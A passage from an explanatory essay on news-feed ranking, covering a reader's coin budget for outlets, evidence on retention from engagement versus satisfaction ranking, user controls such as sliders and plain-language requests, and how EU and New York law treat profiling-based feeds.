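| 3 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.49, 0.26, 0.25 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.49, 0.30, 0.21 | A, B, C |

The coins first lift A above B. A's better position then brings it more clicks, which lift it above C. By the third round, the feed has the order the reader asked for and keeps it. With a weight of 0.2, A would stay in second place.

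Clicks reflect readers' tastes as well as position, which can matter a great deal for news. Capozza and colleagues cite an estimate that a day in the top five places on Yandex News, Russia's largest news aggregator, brings an outlet nearly 380,000 extra visitors.

Shuffling some posts or adjusting clicks for position would reduce the feed's influence on click data, but the feed can also influence how people allocate coins. People can give coins only to outlets they have heard of, and they may have heard of them from the feed. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X, the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after they switched the algorithm off. If the platform had asked those people to divide coins among the accounts they followed, the earlier algorithmic ranking would have affected their answers.

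### Retention and revenue

Companies worry that people will use a platform less if its ranking relies less on engagement. The usual measure of this is retention, the extent to which users keep coming back.

Dropping engagement predictions altogether reduces use. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Capozza and colleagues describe a more drastic experiment with 8 million social media users in India. It replaced the algorithm's choices with random ones, and use fell by 35%.

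The effects of adding other signals to an engagement-based ranking can reverse over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed several measures of quality, including ones for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active than everyone else after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and then grown.

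Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. On that schedule, both companies would have concluded that lower quality was better for business.

In 2024, several platforms told the workshop that predicted survey answers were related to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using them in ranking helped. Companies have since published some:

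- Meta tested the new Reels ranking on more than 10 million users. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, high survey ratings became 5.4% more common, and retention improved by an amount that the company doesn't give.
- Li and colleagues' seven-day test raised their measure of retention by about 0.04% and time in the app by 0.3–0.4%.
- Bakhshi and colleagues report higher retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day test.
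- *SaFRO* (2026) describes a two-month test on Kuaishou's video search. Compared with a ranking designed for engagement, one designed for satisfaction brought more clicks and watch time, and its advantage in retention grew over the 60 days.

Using satisfaction as well as engagement can therefore benefit a platform. There is little reason to expect the same from the coins in the example, because the companies looked for survey questions whose answers agree with continued use. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Li and colleagues checked their survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also engaged more. These questions measure enjoyment of a video, and a system that predicts enjoyment better should keep people watching. Ranking by which news outlets people say they want could instead make them use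 the platform less. Cunningham and colleagues note that not every survey that platforms tried was related to retention, and companies have little reason to publicise the ones that weren't.

In the example, suppose the reader's chances of clicking on a post from A, B and C are in the ratio 25 to 30 to 45. Changing the feed from five, six and nine posts to 12, six and two would then cut their clicks by about 20%. The reader might value the new feed enough to visit more often, or might find it worthy but dull and gradually stop visiting. None of the company tests can settle this, because they were about videos rather than the reliability of news.

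The closest evidence on reliability is a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020 that Cunningham and colleagues describe. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely people were to call them "worth your time", views of misinformation fell by 12%. The posts people thought worthwhile were more often accurate, even though people hadn't said anything about accuracy.

Neither Meta nor Li and colleagues report revenue, which depends on more than time spent. Capozza and colleagues describe a model in which a platform funded by advertising can gain from harmful content that raises engagement, while one funded by subscriptions has less to gain because dissatisfied users don't renew. One of Kim and colleagues' participants suggested a paid tier with better controls, and another suggested rewarding advertisers who place ads beside reliable content. A paid tier would help only the people who bought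 it, who probably aren't the ones who see the most unreliable news.

### Budgets, sliders and plain language

Platforms can apply predictions from surveys without users seeing them. They can also let people change their own feeds, and by 2026 many did so in some form. X and Instagram let users switch to a chronological feed, and Bluesky lets them subscribe to rankings built by other people. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (October 2025) reported a "Not Interested" button for recommended videos that didn't suit the user. In August 2026, Google announced a way for users to adjust their Discover feed with plain-language requests.

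Few people use such controls. Most platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that a low single-digit percentage of users adjusted anything beyond whom they follow. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform increased the use of a control as much as tenfold by making it more visible, for example by attaching it to every post.

People who don't change a setting aren't necessarily happy with it. Meta found that only 0.72% of people chose to hide the like counts on posts when the counts were visible by default, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Most of that 35% would presumably not have hidden the counts themselves. So the default weight a platform gives to coins will matter more than the range of weights it offers in a menu.

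The platform could avoid some of these problems by asking everyone to allocate a budget. Once or twice a year, it could show each person a short list of outlets or types of news and ask them to divide ten coins among them. This takes about a minute, but someone who wants to get back to their feed may answer at random.

Readers can adjust sliders at any time and in small steps. Kim and colleagues suggest sliders for the values their participants mentioned most, such as trustworthiness and diversity. An earlier research tool, Gobo, had settings for qualities such as seriousness, rudeness and politics. Unlike coins, sliders don't force a trade-off unless raising one lowers the others. A reader who sets A, B and C all to the maximum has asked for equal shares, perhaps without realising it.

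Sliders also limit people to the qualities a designer thought of. Kim and colleagues warn that a fixed set of sliders conveys the designer's idea of a good feed and could nudge users toward it. A slider for trustworthiness, for example, implies that everyone should want some trustworthiness in their feed, and somebody other than the user has to decide which outlets count as trustworthy.

With plain-language instructions, users don't have to choose from a fixed list. A user might write, "More factual news, and less about celebrities unless it's football," and a language model would translate the request into a ranking. This suits people whose wishes don't fit any slider. Kim and colleagues point out that a feed that changes immediately would show users the effect of their words.

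The designers' judgements remain, however, and become harder to see, because the model has to interpret "factual" and convert "more" into a number of extra posts. Capozza and colleagues expect language models to make it very cheap to score articles for reliability, but add that such scores automate the judgement of whoever labelled the training examples. A platform could show the user the model's interpretation as a budget, such as "12 posts in 20 from these outlets, up from five", so that the user could check and correct the numbers.

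Workshop participants also doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. That was in 2024, when chatbots were newer, and people may now find it more natural to type a request. But they still have to notice a problem with their feed before they can describe it.

None of these methods helps people who can't tell which outlets are reliable, a problem that two of Kim and colleagues' interviewees had. If the reader in the example mistook C for the reliable outlet and gave it six coins, the quota would give C 12 places, more than it would have earned from clicks. A plain-language request for "reliable news" would serve this reader better, because the system would have to identify the reliable outlets. A platform that uses coins could instead show a reliability score beside each outlet. Braghieri and colleagues found that such scores led people to follow somewhat more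 reliable pages.

People can also misuse controls when their choices affect what others see. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who reported posts to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms respond by limiting how much any one user's reports count. Budgets that affect only the user's own feed avoid this problem, as do Google's lists of preferred sources, but the problem returns if the platform trains a shared model on everyone's budgets.

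### Express choices and the law

Lawmakers have begun to treat feeds that rely on data about a user differently from feeds that rely on the user's own instructions. According to Capozza and colleagues, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to disclose the main factors in their recommendations and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their preferences.

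A chronological feed clearly meets this requirement. A feed that follows a fixed quota set by the reader is less clear, but it seems closer to following an instruction than to profiling. A model that uses the reader's coins to predict what they would think of outlet D looks much more like profiling, even though it started from a stated preference.

Having the option may not change much, because few users switch feeds voluntarily, as Capozza and colleagues caution.

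New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, makes this distinction more explicitly. It requires a parent's consent before a platform can use data about a minor to select or rank posts in their feed. It exempts posts from accounts that the minor has expressly asked to see, as long as the platform doesn't use other data about the minor to rank them. So a feed that used coins to choose outlets and clicks to choose posts within each outlet would probably not qualify for the exemption.

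The exception treats following an account as an explicit choice. But most of the adults in Braghieri and colleagues' experiment usually followed news pages because of a friend's post or a suggestion from Facebook, so a feed that shows only followed accounts can still depend heavily on earlier rankings.
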